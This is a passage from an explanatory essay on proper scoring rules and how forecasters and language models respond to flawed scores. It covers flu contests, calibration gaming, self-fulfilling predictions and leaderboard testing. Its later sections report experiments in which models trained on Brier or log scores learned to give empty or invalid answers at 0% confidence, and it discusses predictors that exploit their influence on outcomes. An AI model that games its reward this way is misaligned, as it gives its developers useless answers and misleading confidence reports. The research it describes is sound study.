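The best report gives zero probability to week 4, which the team thinks is the most likely. It still gets full credit if the season peaks that week, because all of its probability is in the weeks on either side. The expected score improves from −0.637 to −0.462, where a perfect score is zero.

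The proof involves blurring the report by spreading each week's probability evenly over that week and its two neighbours. The blurred probability for any week is one third of the credit for that week, so the multibin score is the ordinary logarithmic score of the blurred report, plus a constant. Because the ordinary score is proper, the team does best when the *blurred* report matches its belief. In the table, the last column is three times the second, so the blurred report matches the belief exactly. To get a match, the team usually has to submit a narrower distribution than it believes. When no report gives an exact match, the best one can still be very misleading. In another of Bracher's examples, a team that believes there is a 60% chance of a peak in week 2 does best by reporting a 91% chance of a peak in week 3.

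To see how much teams could have gained, Bracher took the Los Alamos National Laboratory's national forecasts for the 2016–17 season, treated them as honest beliefs, and calculated which reports would have the best expected scores. These reports would have scored better on all seven of the contest's targets. The largest gain was for the share of visits one week ahead, where the average score would have risen from −0.30 to −0.19, which is like raising the typical credit from 74% to 83%. The reports had spikes with gaps between them, which would have made them of little use to health officials.

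This exercise measured the incentive and did not test whether teams had acted on it, but it does suggest that Los Alamos hadn't exploited the score fully. The team could have scored higher, and the original forecasts that Bracher illustrates for the start of the season had a single peak, unlike the improved versions. Bracher strongly doubted that any team had consciously gamed the score. But teams often adjust their models to do well on past seasons under the contest's own score, which could have led them towards gaming it without noticing. Searching every team's forecasts for unexplained gaps would be a useful test.

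Nicholas Reich and others who worked on the contests had acknowledged that the score was improper before Bracher's criticism, and their published reply discussed which scores were useful for public health. Proper scoring is compatible with usefulness for public health. Bracher recommended ranking teams by a proper score and reporting a more intuitive measure alongside it.

The contest also set a floor of −10 on the logarithmic score, so that a single forecast of 0% couldn't ruin a team's score. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, a later paper by Bracher, Reich and others (2020), notes that this change makes the score improper too. The effect is tiny in comparison, because a team gains by reporting 0% only for outcomes it thinks have less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance.

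FluSight teams now forecast hospital admissions. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, evaluated those forecasts with a score based on intervals. For an interval meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time, the penalty is the interval's width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Raising the upper end by one admission adds one point to the penalty for width but removes ten points if the outcome is higher than the new upper end. This lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of a higher outcome is above 10%, so teams do best by putting the upper end where they believe that chance is 10%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end.

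A similar wish for an intuitive score caused a mistake at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench. Its Brier Index converts Brier scores to a scale on which 100 is perfect. A reader pointed out that for a single question the index depends on the absolute error, which rewards exaggeration. The institute agreed that the conversion could make a proper score improper, and published a correction explaining that its ranking was unaffected because converting everyone's final average doesn't change their order. The incentive to exaggerate would matter only if someone paid forecasters according to the index.

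### Judging only the disasters

The public often looks back at forecasts only after something terrible has happened. In an earlier example, a newspaper checked a forecaster's probabilities only after floods, so the forecaster would score best by always reporting 100%. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) studies the same problem for forecasts of quantities.

They simulated 10,000 outcomes of a quantity that varies around zero, like the height of a river above or below its normal level. A third of its variance was predictable. One forecaster knew the predictable part and reported it honestly. Another knew only the long-run average. The third, whom they called the extremist, knew as much as the first but always added 2.5, or two and a half standard deviations of the quantity. The table shows their average errors and logarithmic scores. Lower is better for both.

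| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% | Log score, all outcomes | Log score, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed and honest | 0.64 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Knows only the average | 0.80 | 2.04 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist was by far the worst of the three over all outcomes, but the best on the highest 5% of them. Very high outcomes mostly result from bad luck that nobody could have predicted, so an honest forecast is almost always too low for them. The problem disappears when the quantity is highly predictable, because the honest forecaster can then predict the extremes.

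The same bias can mislead a business that has no dishonest forecasters. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then checks whether its forecast was too low. If the shop only checks on such days, it will usually find that the forecast was too low, even if its forecasts are right on average. A manager who then raises every forecast will throw away a lot of strawberries.

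For some forecasters the stakes are much higher. Lerch and colleagues cite the trial of six Italian scientists and an official after an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009. A court convicted all seven of manslaughter in 2012 and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeals court later cleared the scientists and reduced the official's sentence to two years. Lerch and colleagues also note that journalists gave a lot of attention to economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis. Neither example shows that anyone has exaggerated a risk to avoid blame or win attention, but the L'Aquila convictions give scientists an obvious reason to exaggerate.

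The simplest remedy is to select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. A newspaper could check every time the forecaster gave at least a 50% chance of a flood, which would expose anyone who always predicted them. It would also need to check the lower forecasts to find the floods the forecaster missed.

Another remedy emphasizes extremes while keeping the score proper. The forecaster gives a probability that the river will exceed each of several heights, and the verifier calculates a Brier score for each height, giving the dangerous ones more weight. Each height's weight is fixed in advance, so it is the same whether or not the river floods. When Lerch and colleagues used such a score, counting only the range above the top 5% threshold, the honest forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575.

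The forecaster who knew only the average scored 0.019, almost as good as the best, so it would take a lot of data to tell the two apart with this score. In further simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that the ordinary logarithmic score over all outcomes was often better at identifying the correct forecast, even when the goal was to evaluate forecasts of extremes. An organisation that wants to know who forecasts floods well may therefore learn more by scoring the forecasts for dry years too.

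### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

Calibration is an attractive test of forecasters because it is easy to explain: it should rain on about 30% of the days when a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. But if it rains on 30% of all days, a forecaster can pass by saying 30% every day.

Suppose another forecaster says 10% on half of the days and 60% on the rest, and it rains on 5% of the first group and 55% of the second. These forecasts are five percentage points too high, so they are less well calibrated than the constant 30%. But their Brier score is better, at 0.15 compared with 0.21, because they separate the wetter days from the drier ones. The Brier score can be split into a penalty for poor calibration, here 0.0025, and a second part that improves as the forecaster separates the days better. The full score is proper, but a client who uses only the calibration penalty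 will prefer the constant forecaster, who knows less.

The constant forecaster has to know how often it rains. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can pass a calibration test in the long run without knowing even that, no matter what the weather does.

Foster and Vohra's forecaster manages this by choosing partly at random. Any fixed rule would fail if it rained whenever the forecast was below 50% and stayed dry otherwise. One way to randomise is to allow only the reports 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and keep a tally for each of how many more days it has rained after that report than the report implied. The tally can never be negative for 0% or positive for 100%. So either some report has a tally of zero, and the forecaster uses it, or there are two neighbouring reports, say 40% and 50%, where it has rained too often after the lower one and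 too rarely after the higher one.

The forecaster then picks one of the two at random, favouring the one whose tally is closer to zero. Rain would make the tally for 40% worse and the tally for 50% better, and a dry day would do the reverse. If the forecaster picks each report with the right probability, these effects nearly cancel on average, so the tallies stay close to zero whatever the weather. The forecaster can make the calibration as good as they like by using more closely spaced reports.

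Someone using this method learns nothing about tomorrow's weather. Passing a calibration test therefore doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything, although failing one reveals a problem.

### Calibration measures that reward honesty

Calibration measures can also give knowledgeable forecasters a reason to lie. A common measure groups forecasts by the probability reported, finds the gap in each group between the number of events that happened and the number the forecasts implied, and adds up the gaps. Suppose a doctor believes that two patients have a 40% and a 60% chance of a tumour. If the doctor reports those probabilities, each patient forms a separate group, and the expected total gap is 0.96. If the doctor reports 50% for both, they form one group, and the gap is zero whenever exactly one of them has a tumour. The expected gap falls to 0.48, so the doctor can expect to look better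 calibrated by hiding which patient is at greater risk.

Forecasters who see outcomes as they go can also game the measure by cancelling out past bad luck. Suppose a forecaster has honestly given a 50% chance of rain on 100 days, and it rained on 55 of them, five more than expected. Each of the 50 remaining days has a 40% chance of rain. Honest reports would leave the gap of five in place and add about 2.8 on average through chance, for an expected total gap of about 7.8. But if the forecaster keeps saying 50%, it should rain on about 20 of those days instead of the 25 implied, which offsets the earlier surplus and lowers the expected total gap to about 2.8.

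*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) found that none of the existing measures it examined came close to rewarding honesty when forecasts are made in sequence. In some simple cases, a dishonest forecaster's penalty could stay at zero or grow very slowly with the number of forecasts, while an honest forecaster's penalty grew much faster.

Haghtalab and colleagues' solution is to calculate the penalty from only a random selection of the forecasts. Forecasters can't tell which past errors will count, so cancelling them is harder. The researchers proved that an honest forecaster's expected penalty under this measure is at most a constant multiple of the lowest one possible, which limits the reward for lying but doesn't remove it.

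Random selection doesn't work for every measure. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) examines U-Calibration, which compares the forecasts with the best constant forecast under every proper score within a certain range, then takes the largest shortfall. Although each of those scores rewards honesty, forecasters can improve their U-Calibration result by exaggerating their uncertainty, and random selection alone can't prevent this. They can also exploit sudden jumps in the measure, but this requires very particular probabilities, and the advantage largely disappears if those probabilities are slightly blurred.

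The problem is easier when forecasters submit all their probabilities before seeing any outcomes, as a doctor might for a group of patients. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) presents a measure for this case under which no report does better in expectation than the honest one. For forecasts made in sequence, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) defines weaker standards, which limit the gain from lying to a certain amount or a certain multiple. It also distinguishes guarantees that hold only when the outcomes are independent from those that hold however the outcomes are related. This matters for weather and elections, where surprises often come together.

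Even a perfectly truthful measure of calibration must give a good result to a forecaster who always reports the base rate, because those forecasts are calibrated. An organisation that wants skill as well as honesty should therefore reward forecasters based on a proper score, such as the Brier score, and show them their calibration as feedback. Developers face a similar choice when they reward language models for stating how confident they are (see "What models do under the same kinds of score").

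## Forecasts that change what they predict

All the scores described so far rest on the assumption that a forecast has no effect on the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) that McCarthy, who gave the general recipe for proper scores in 1956, stated this assumption explicitly. The assumption is safe for rain, but not for bank runs, epidemics or elections, where people's reactions to a forecast can change the outcome.

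A prediction is *performative* if publishing it changes the probability of the outcome. Such a prediction changes the event itself rather than falsifying the record, which can be perfectly accurate.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability *r*, the chance of a run becomes

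*r* − 1.5(*r* − 0.1)(*r* − 0.6)(*r* − 0.9)

A forecast is *self-consistent* if it still matches the chance of the event after people have read it. This bank has three self-consistent forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, because each makes one of the brackets zero.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
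| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecast of 100% would get the best score, but it isn't self-consistent, because a run would still be slightly less than certain after that forecast. A forecaster who wanted the best score would therefore exaggerate, and would almost guarantee a run that a forecast of 10% would probably have prevented.

The formula used to prove the Brier score proper explains why. If *q* is the chance of a run after publication, the expected score is (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). For an ordinary event, the report can't change the second term. Here it can, and that term shrinks as *q* approaches 0% or 100%, so the forecaster gains by making the event more predictable. A small departure from a self-consistent forecast adds very little to the first term and can reduce the second by more.

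Even when a forecast only weakly influences the outcome, the forecaster can get a better score by misreporting. Suppose the chance of a run at another bank is 24% plus a fifth of the published forecast. Only a forecast of 30% matches the chance it produces, and its expected score is 0.210. The forecaster gets the best expected score, 0.207, by reporting about 23%, which lowers the chance of a run to about 29%. This makes the bank slightly safer, but the forecaster is also telling depositors that it is safer than it is.

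### How dishonest the best report can be

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score has this problem for some events, including events with only one self-consistent forecast. Under mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, a self-consistent forecast strictly between 0% and 100% almost never has the best expected score. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown that proper scores can reward experts for manipulating the world, and proposed a remedy involving audits.

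The best report is only slightly dishonest when the forecast has little influence on the event. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the gap between the best report and the resulting chance is at most the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 50%. At the second bank, each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the chance of a run, and the best report is about 27 points from 50%, so the gap can be at most about 5 points, which is also its actual size. If each extra point in a forecast never moved the chance by more than 0.1 points, the gap would be at most 5 points for any report.

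For yes-or-no events, other proper scores can make the gap as small as the designer likes, if the designer knows a limit on how much the forecast can influence the event. But these scores make the stakes very uneven. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, an expert would have millions of dollars at stake for forecasts near 67% and only a few cents for forecasts near 50%. The scores also favour either the highest or the lowest of several self-consistent forecasts, so the forecaster at the first bank would still have a reason to prefer either calm or panic.

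With three or more possible outcomes, no proper score can make the gap between the best report and the resulting probabilities arbitrarily small for every event with a given limit on the forecast's influence. The researchers also simulated 948 events, each with five possible outcomes whose probabilities depended on the forecast in a randomly chosen way. The gap averaged 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. Nobody knows whether real forecasts influence events as strongly as the simulated ones did.

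### When the forecast decides who gets treated

Many forecasts affect events because people use them to make decisions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it.

If the forecast chance of death is above 70%, these patients get extra care, which cuts their chance of death to 20%. Otherwise it stays at 90%, so no forecast can match the risk that results from it. A forecast of exactly 70% has the best expected Brier score, 0.13, but the patients then get no extra care and most of them die. A forecaster who says 90%, the true risk without extra care, gets them the care but expects a much worse score of 0.65.

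The hospital could ask for two forecasts instead, one for each treatment. If the forecast can affect the patient only through the choice of treatment, the right answers are 90% and 20% whatever the forecaster says. Climate scientists do something similar when they predict temperatures for several levels of future emissions.

Asking for two forecasts, one with care and one without, restores a correct answer, but the forecaster can still score better by lying. A forecaster who honestly reports 90% without care and 20% with it expects a score of 0.16, because the hospital will give the care and the outcome is then fairly uncertain. If the forecaster falsely reports 95% with care, the hospital will see no point in providing it. The 95% is then never tested, and the forecaster is scored only on the correct 90%, for a better expected score of 0.09.

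Othman and Sandholm proved a general version of this in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). Hudson explains that if a decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honesty the best strategy for a single forecaster unless the score depends on which outcomes the decision maker prefers.

In 2025, Boeken and colleagues extended the result to cases where people respond to forecasts in other ways. If people tend to respond to honest forecasts by choosing the less predictable option, a forecaster may score best by giving a dishonest forecast even for the option people end up choosing. No ordinary score that distinguishes good forecasts from bad ones is proper for every way people might respond.

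### Five ways to restore honesty

The hospital could randomise some of its decisions, a method that Hudson credits to Chen and others in 2011. Suppose it follows the forecasts nine times out of ten and does the opposite otherwise, and divides each Brier score by the probability of the treatment it chose. The forecaster's expected score is then the sum of its expected scores for the two treatments, whichever one it steers the hospital towards. Honest forecasts give 0.25, and falsely reporting 95% with care raises this to about 0.81. But the hospital would have to deny care by lottery to people it expects to save. Doing this less often would mean needing many more patients to test the forecasts.

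Another method is to *keep some forecasts from anyone who could act on them*. An organisation could set aside a few forecasts at random, unread, and score only those. Forecasters who didn't know which ones would be scored would do best to report how likely the event would be if nobody read the forecast. That is the 90% the hospital needs to know. It is less useful to depositors, who would learn the chance of a run among people who hadn't seen the number. The organisation would also miss some warnings, which may be unacceptable if the danger is serious. A milder version is to forecast only the near future. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid forecasters who did this because new public health measures would hardly affect case numbers so soon.

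Hudson proposes *scoring competing forecasters against each other*. Each forecaster receives their own score minus the average of the others' scores, as in the competitive scores that inspired the ELF lottery. A forecaster then gains nothing by making the outcome easier to predict, because that helps their rivals equally.

Suppose a hospital acts on the more favourable forecast for each treatment, and two forecasters both say that 95% of patients will die with extra care. Neither beats the other. If one switches to the honest forecast of 20%, the hospital will provide the care. The honest forecaster then expects a Brier score of 0.16, and the liar expects 0.72. Hudson proves that honesty is stable under this arrangement, and that in any stable outcome the decision maker takes the best option.

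The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which real forecasters rarely do. The hospital must also believe the more favourable forecast when two forecasters disagree, though if there are only two in total it can use their average instead.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that made forecasts for a simulated decision maker with eight options. He designed the training to let the networks exploit their influence on the decision. Without competition, their accuracy across all the options soon fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy and results both kept improving, even when the networks had slightly different information. This is evidence that competition can work as a remedy, but it doesn't show that models trained in the usual way would manipulate anyone.

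The hospital could also *pay the forecaster for the result it wants*, such as patients surviving. The forecaster would then want the hospital to make good decisions. Judging the National Weather Service by tornado deaths, as Bewley and colleagues recommended, would have a similar effect. However, the hospital has to be able to state everything it values, and a forecaster can earn the full payment with inaccurate probabilities if they lead to the right choice. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a bonus for accuracy fixes the problem of inaccurate probabilities, provided the bonus is too small to make the forecaster favor a worse treatment.

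Finally, Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring only the gap between the forecast and the chance it produces, dropping the *q*(1 − *q*) term that rewards predictability. All three self-consistent forecasts for the first bank would then get a perfect expected score. The verifier can't observe the chance directly, but can get an unbiased estimate of the squared gap from as few as two similar cases for each option chosen. A verifier could find such cases among patients, but not for a bank that can fail only once.

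A forecaster scored on the gap can still choose between 10% and 90%, which have very different consequences for depositors. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes that an AI predictor answer with a set of values, constructed to treat all self-fulfilling values even-handedly. The predictor then doesn't have to choose one forecast, but its answer still influences the outcome.

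### Predict-O-Matic

The best-known account of this problem in AI is a short story by Abram Demski, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, in which a company builds a machine that learns to predict anything people ask about. An intern worries that stocks will rise if the machine predicts they will, so it could choose among several forecasts that would all come true. A mathematician on the staff replies that the machine only adjusts its answers to be more like what happened in the past, and does not plan how to be right.

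Suppose each new forecast for the first bank is the chance of a run that the previous forecast produced. If the first forecast is 50%, the next is 47.6%, and the series settles at 10%. If it starts at 70%, it settles at 90%. Depositors may still panic, depending on the first forecast, but the machine never reaches the false 100% that would score best. In *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson study training of this kind, in which the learning algorithm treats the outcome as fixed when it adjusts the forecast. The forecasts don't always settle, and in the hospital example they would swing between 90% and 20%.

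Hudson lists ways a predictor might come to exploit its influence even though nobody trained it to. It might search for the answer with the best expected score. Developers or customers might keep choosing whichever predictors scored best, including those that had made events easier to predict. Or a model trained on historical data, which it couldn't influence, might behave differently once people began acting on its forecasts.

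An economist in the story compares the machine to a prediction market and raises the opposite worry, that people who profit from knowing something before others do can also profit by causing a surprise. Demski did not endorse any character's view, and has said the ending was partly meant to suggest that none of them had got it right. The story is a useful list of possibilities, but it isn't evidence for any of them.

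### Bettors who moved the price of Bitcoin

Traders on prediction markets have done something close to what the economist feared. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a bet on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise over a five-minute window. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) found in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* that large Bitcoin orders then began arriving in the last ten seconds before the bets closed. On Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, net order flow in those seconds rose by about 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the bet was close to even, which is when a large order was most likely to decide it. In those cases, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, which suggests that the orders did not reflect real news.

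Traders who had sold these bets might have been buying Bitcoin to protect themselves. Dai and colleagues argue that such traders would have bought gradually, with little reason to buy once a bet was nearly decided. Yet in the 10% of windows with the most unusual late orders, when those orders went against a side with at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. Part of this difference comes from selecting windows by their unusual orders, because large orders move prices whatever their purpose.

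The best evidence came from a rule change in August 2026, when Polymarket began settling the bets on an average price. It soon used the average over the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second push counted only a sixth as much. The pattern of late orders largely disappeared. The 921 accounts that the researchers had identified as likely manipulators made $7.4 million in suspicious windows in the 79 days before the change, and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Their profits would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because the researchers had picked these accounts for being profitable, but that can't explain why the late orders faded.

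Behaviour therefore changed when the reward appeared and again when it shrank. In a comparison bet, which lasted fifteen minutes and had the same settlement rule, late orders rose by only about 7%. No trader has admitted to gaming the bet, but these differences are stronger evidence of it than a suspicious pattern alone. However, the traders moved the price with their money rather than by publishing a forecast.

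### Weaker cases

Sempere (2020), in *Inner and Outer Alignment Failures in current forecasting systems*, lists other ways in which forecasts and events affect each other. An investor may predict that a company will become more valuable, then buy it and sell its unproductive assets. The investor is deliberately steering the outcome, but this can be legal and useful, and the reward comes from the company's value, not a forecasting score. A share may also rise because people hear that Warren Buffett expects it to. That forecast would be self-fulfilling, but if some people buy because they think Buffett knows something, part of the rise reflects real information.

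Sempere also suggests that forecasting systems have an incentive to make the world more uniform, and gives the example of states that made people adopt surnames. Governments did simplify the world in this way, but they did it to make people easier to track, tax and conscript, and nobody was scoring their predictions.

A forecast can also make itself look accurate without anyone intending it. Suppose a shop expects to sell 50 boxes of strawberries, orders 50 and sells them all. Its forecast looks perfect even if 80 customers wanted a box. A manager judged on the accuracy of sales forecasts could exploit this by always ordering too little, which would cost the shop more than an honest mistake. The example shows an incentive but doesn't show that any manager has acted on it.

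Election forecasts could affect elections by changing who votes. Some people think that overconfident forecasts of a victory for Hillary Clinton in 2016 kept some Democrats at home. The Democratic vote rose from about 66 million in 2016 to 81 million in 2020, but this is weak evidence for that view, because the Republican vote also rose, from about 63 million to 74 million, and forecasts favoured the Democrat both times. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that research on bandwagon effects makes it hard to rule out that market prices influence voters. If the 2016 forecasts did reduce Democratic turnout, they helped to defeat the candidate they favoured, which made the forecasters' scores worse.

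### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A good warning can also look wrong because people acted on it. Sempere mentions forecasts of the spread of Ebola, which may have led people to take the measures that contained it. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of rising Covid cases that prompts social distancing. A forecaster in this position gets a worse score for being useful, like the one who got extra care for the patients. The traders who pushed the Bitcoin price, by contrast, profited by bringing about the outcome they had bet on.

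The direction of the change isn't a complete test, because a forecaster can also exaggerate the chance of an outcome to prevent it. A doctor who believes a patient has a 40% chance of dying without extra care might report 90% to make sure the patient gets it. The doctor accepts a worse score to help the patient, but the hospital may have no bed for someone who needs it more. The hospital can't tell this doctor from an honest one unless it knows what the doctor believed would happen without the care.

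Failed forecasts of disaster raise the same difficulty. If an epidemic stays small after an alarming forecast, the warning may have worked, or the forecast may have been wrong from the start. Forecasters can make this easier to check by giving separate forecasts for what will happen with and without new measures. Once a government has acted, its own case counts can test only the forecast with measures, but similar regions that took no action can provide a test of the other.

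## What models do under the same kinds of score

Language model developers use scores at two stages. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many responses to the same prompt, a program or a person rates them, and training makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely. Later, developers run the finished model on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) to compare it with other models and decide what to release.

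Researchers can train two copies of a model with different rewards and keep everything else the same. Nobody can do this with forecasters, so some of the evidence about models is stronger than any of the evidence about people. Other evidence shows only how released models behave, with no record of what their training rewarded.

### Tests that mark answers right or wrong

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that the problem persists partly because of how models are usually graded. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

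Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on a benchmark, guessing would still score higher on average than admitting ignorance.

The difference can be large enough to change a ranking. Suppose two models know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that always guesses scores 70 on average, while the one that says "I don't know" scores 60. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine graded answers as simply right or wrong. The tenth used a ten-point scale, but its instructions could still lead a grader to rate "I don't know" below an answer containing invented facts.

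Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, an answer with a chance *p* of being right has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A penalty of 1 point makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) With the 3-point penalty, the expected score of the model that guessed on 40 questions would fall from 70 points to −20, and the model that abstained would keep its 60.

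The penalty for a wrong answer sets how confident a model should be before it answers, much as an airport's losses set the threshold for fog warnings. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a wrong answer does, but that harm varies between users. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the confidence threshold in the instructions for each question. A model could then adjust how readily it answers, and developers could not object to an unstated threshold. They also want the penalties in the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would do little if all the prominent benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

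The proof and the survey establish an incentive to guess, but they don't show how much of the guessing it causes. Kalai and colleagues themselves give another cause. Before any reinforcement learning, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and it will make some errors even if the text contains none. They expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once. Grading can explain why later training doesn't remove such errors, but not why they arise.

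Experiments that change the reward provide better evidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training in which models earned some credit for saying "I don't know". A moderate amount of credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Giving credit for abstaining is equivalent to penalizing wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns half a point and a wrong answer earns nothing, answering raises the expected score only above 50% confidence. The threshold is the same if abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 1 point.

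Like a tornado warning, however, an answer given under such a rule doesn't reveal whether the confidence behind it was 76% or 99%.

### Rewards for honest confidence

A developer who wants finer information can have the model state the probability that its answer is right, and reward the model with a proper score. But the Brier score fails badly as the only reward, because the model chooses the answer as well as the probability.

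Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right. A model that reports *p* honestly has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), as any forecaster would. This is 0.24 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, and zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong. The model can therefore get a perfect score by writing nonsense and giving it a confidence of 0%. The reported confidence is honest, but the answer is useless. The forecaster who caused a bank run gained in the same way, by making the outcome more predictable.

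Adding one point for a right answer solves the problem. The expected reward is then

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

This rises with *p*, so the model scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. Now the answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and nonsense earns 0.

The reward for being right has to be large enough. If it were only half a point, the expected reward would be 0.5*p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which is negative whenever *p* is below 50%, so nonsense would score better than an honest attempt at any hard question. With the logarithmic score, no fixed reward is large enough, because the penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. If a right answer earns one point, nonsense scores better whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Tripling the reward lowers this threshold to about 13%, but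 no fixed reward lowers it to zero.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved the general result in *Beyond Binary Rewards* and tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained the model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs to answer each question. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack the information to answer. The table shows the results for different rewards. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, across ten bands of confidence.

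| What the training rewarded | Right answers | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (the original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Right answers, with half credit for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Right answers and the logarithmic score | 59.5% | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Right answers and the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
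| Brier score only | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last row shows the failure that the algebra predicts. Damani and colleagues started this run from the model that already got 63% of the answers right. Under the new reward, it soon gave only empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0%, and it scored perfectly on both measures of confidence. Only the reward had changed, so this is much clearer evidence than the drop in tornado warnings in 2012. When they applied the Brier reward only to the part of the response that discussed and stated the confidence, the model kept answering and got 62.0% right.

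The model rewarded only for right answers almost always claimed a confidence of 90% to 100%. Its calibration error was 0.37, which is what a model would get by claiming 100% every time and being right 63% of the time. This wasn't gaming, because the training never scored the model's confidence, and Damani and colleagues asked for it only afterwards. The training didn't worsen calibration on HotpotQA, where the original model was even more overconfident, but it raised the average calibration error on six other sets of questions from 0.40 to 0.46. Adding the Brier score to the reward brought that average down to 0.21, which is still a large error.

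A calibration error of 0.03 is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that was right 62.1% of the time and always claimed 62.1% confidence would be perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score would be 0.235, only slightly worse than the trained model's 0.21. The trained model gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time. For the model rewarded only for right answers, the figure was 50%, so its stated confidence didn't help identify its mistakes.

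Prompting the model to reason about its uncertainty reduced calibration error far less than changing the reward did. In the model rewarded only for right answers, prompting reduced the error from 0.37 to 0.34. When Damani and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other models, adding the Brier score to the reward reduced the error from 0.38 to 0.09 in OLMo-2 and from 0.36 to 0.23 in Qwen3, with almost no change in the share of right answers.

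On HotpotQA, the logarithmic score worked nearly as well as the Brier score, although the model could have gained by writing nonsense whenever it was unsure. In a second experiment, the model saw up to five random draws from five options, predicted the next draw and stated its confidence. With the Brier score, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, with a calibration error of 0.02. With the logarithmic score, it gave an invalid answer and a confidence of 0% almost every time, and predicted none correctly.

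Damani and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. The prompts may also have mattered. In the second experiment, the instructions told the model that it could give the invalid answer if it was very unsure, so it didn't have to discover this option during training. A model can learn to exploit a flaw only if it happens to try the exploit often enough during training for the reward to reinforce it. A developer can't predict whether that will happen from the proof that a score is improper.

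### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, compare the responses of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate and rank the models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, involving 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some developers had tested many versions of a model privately and then published a score only for the version they chose. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google had ten.

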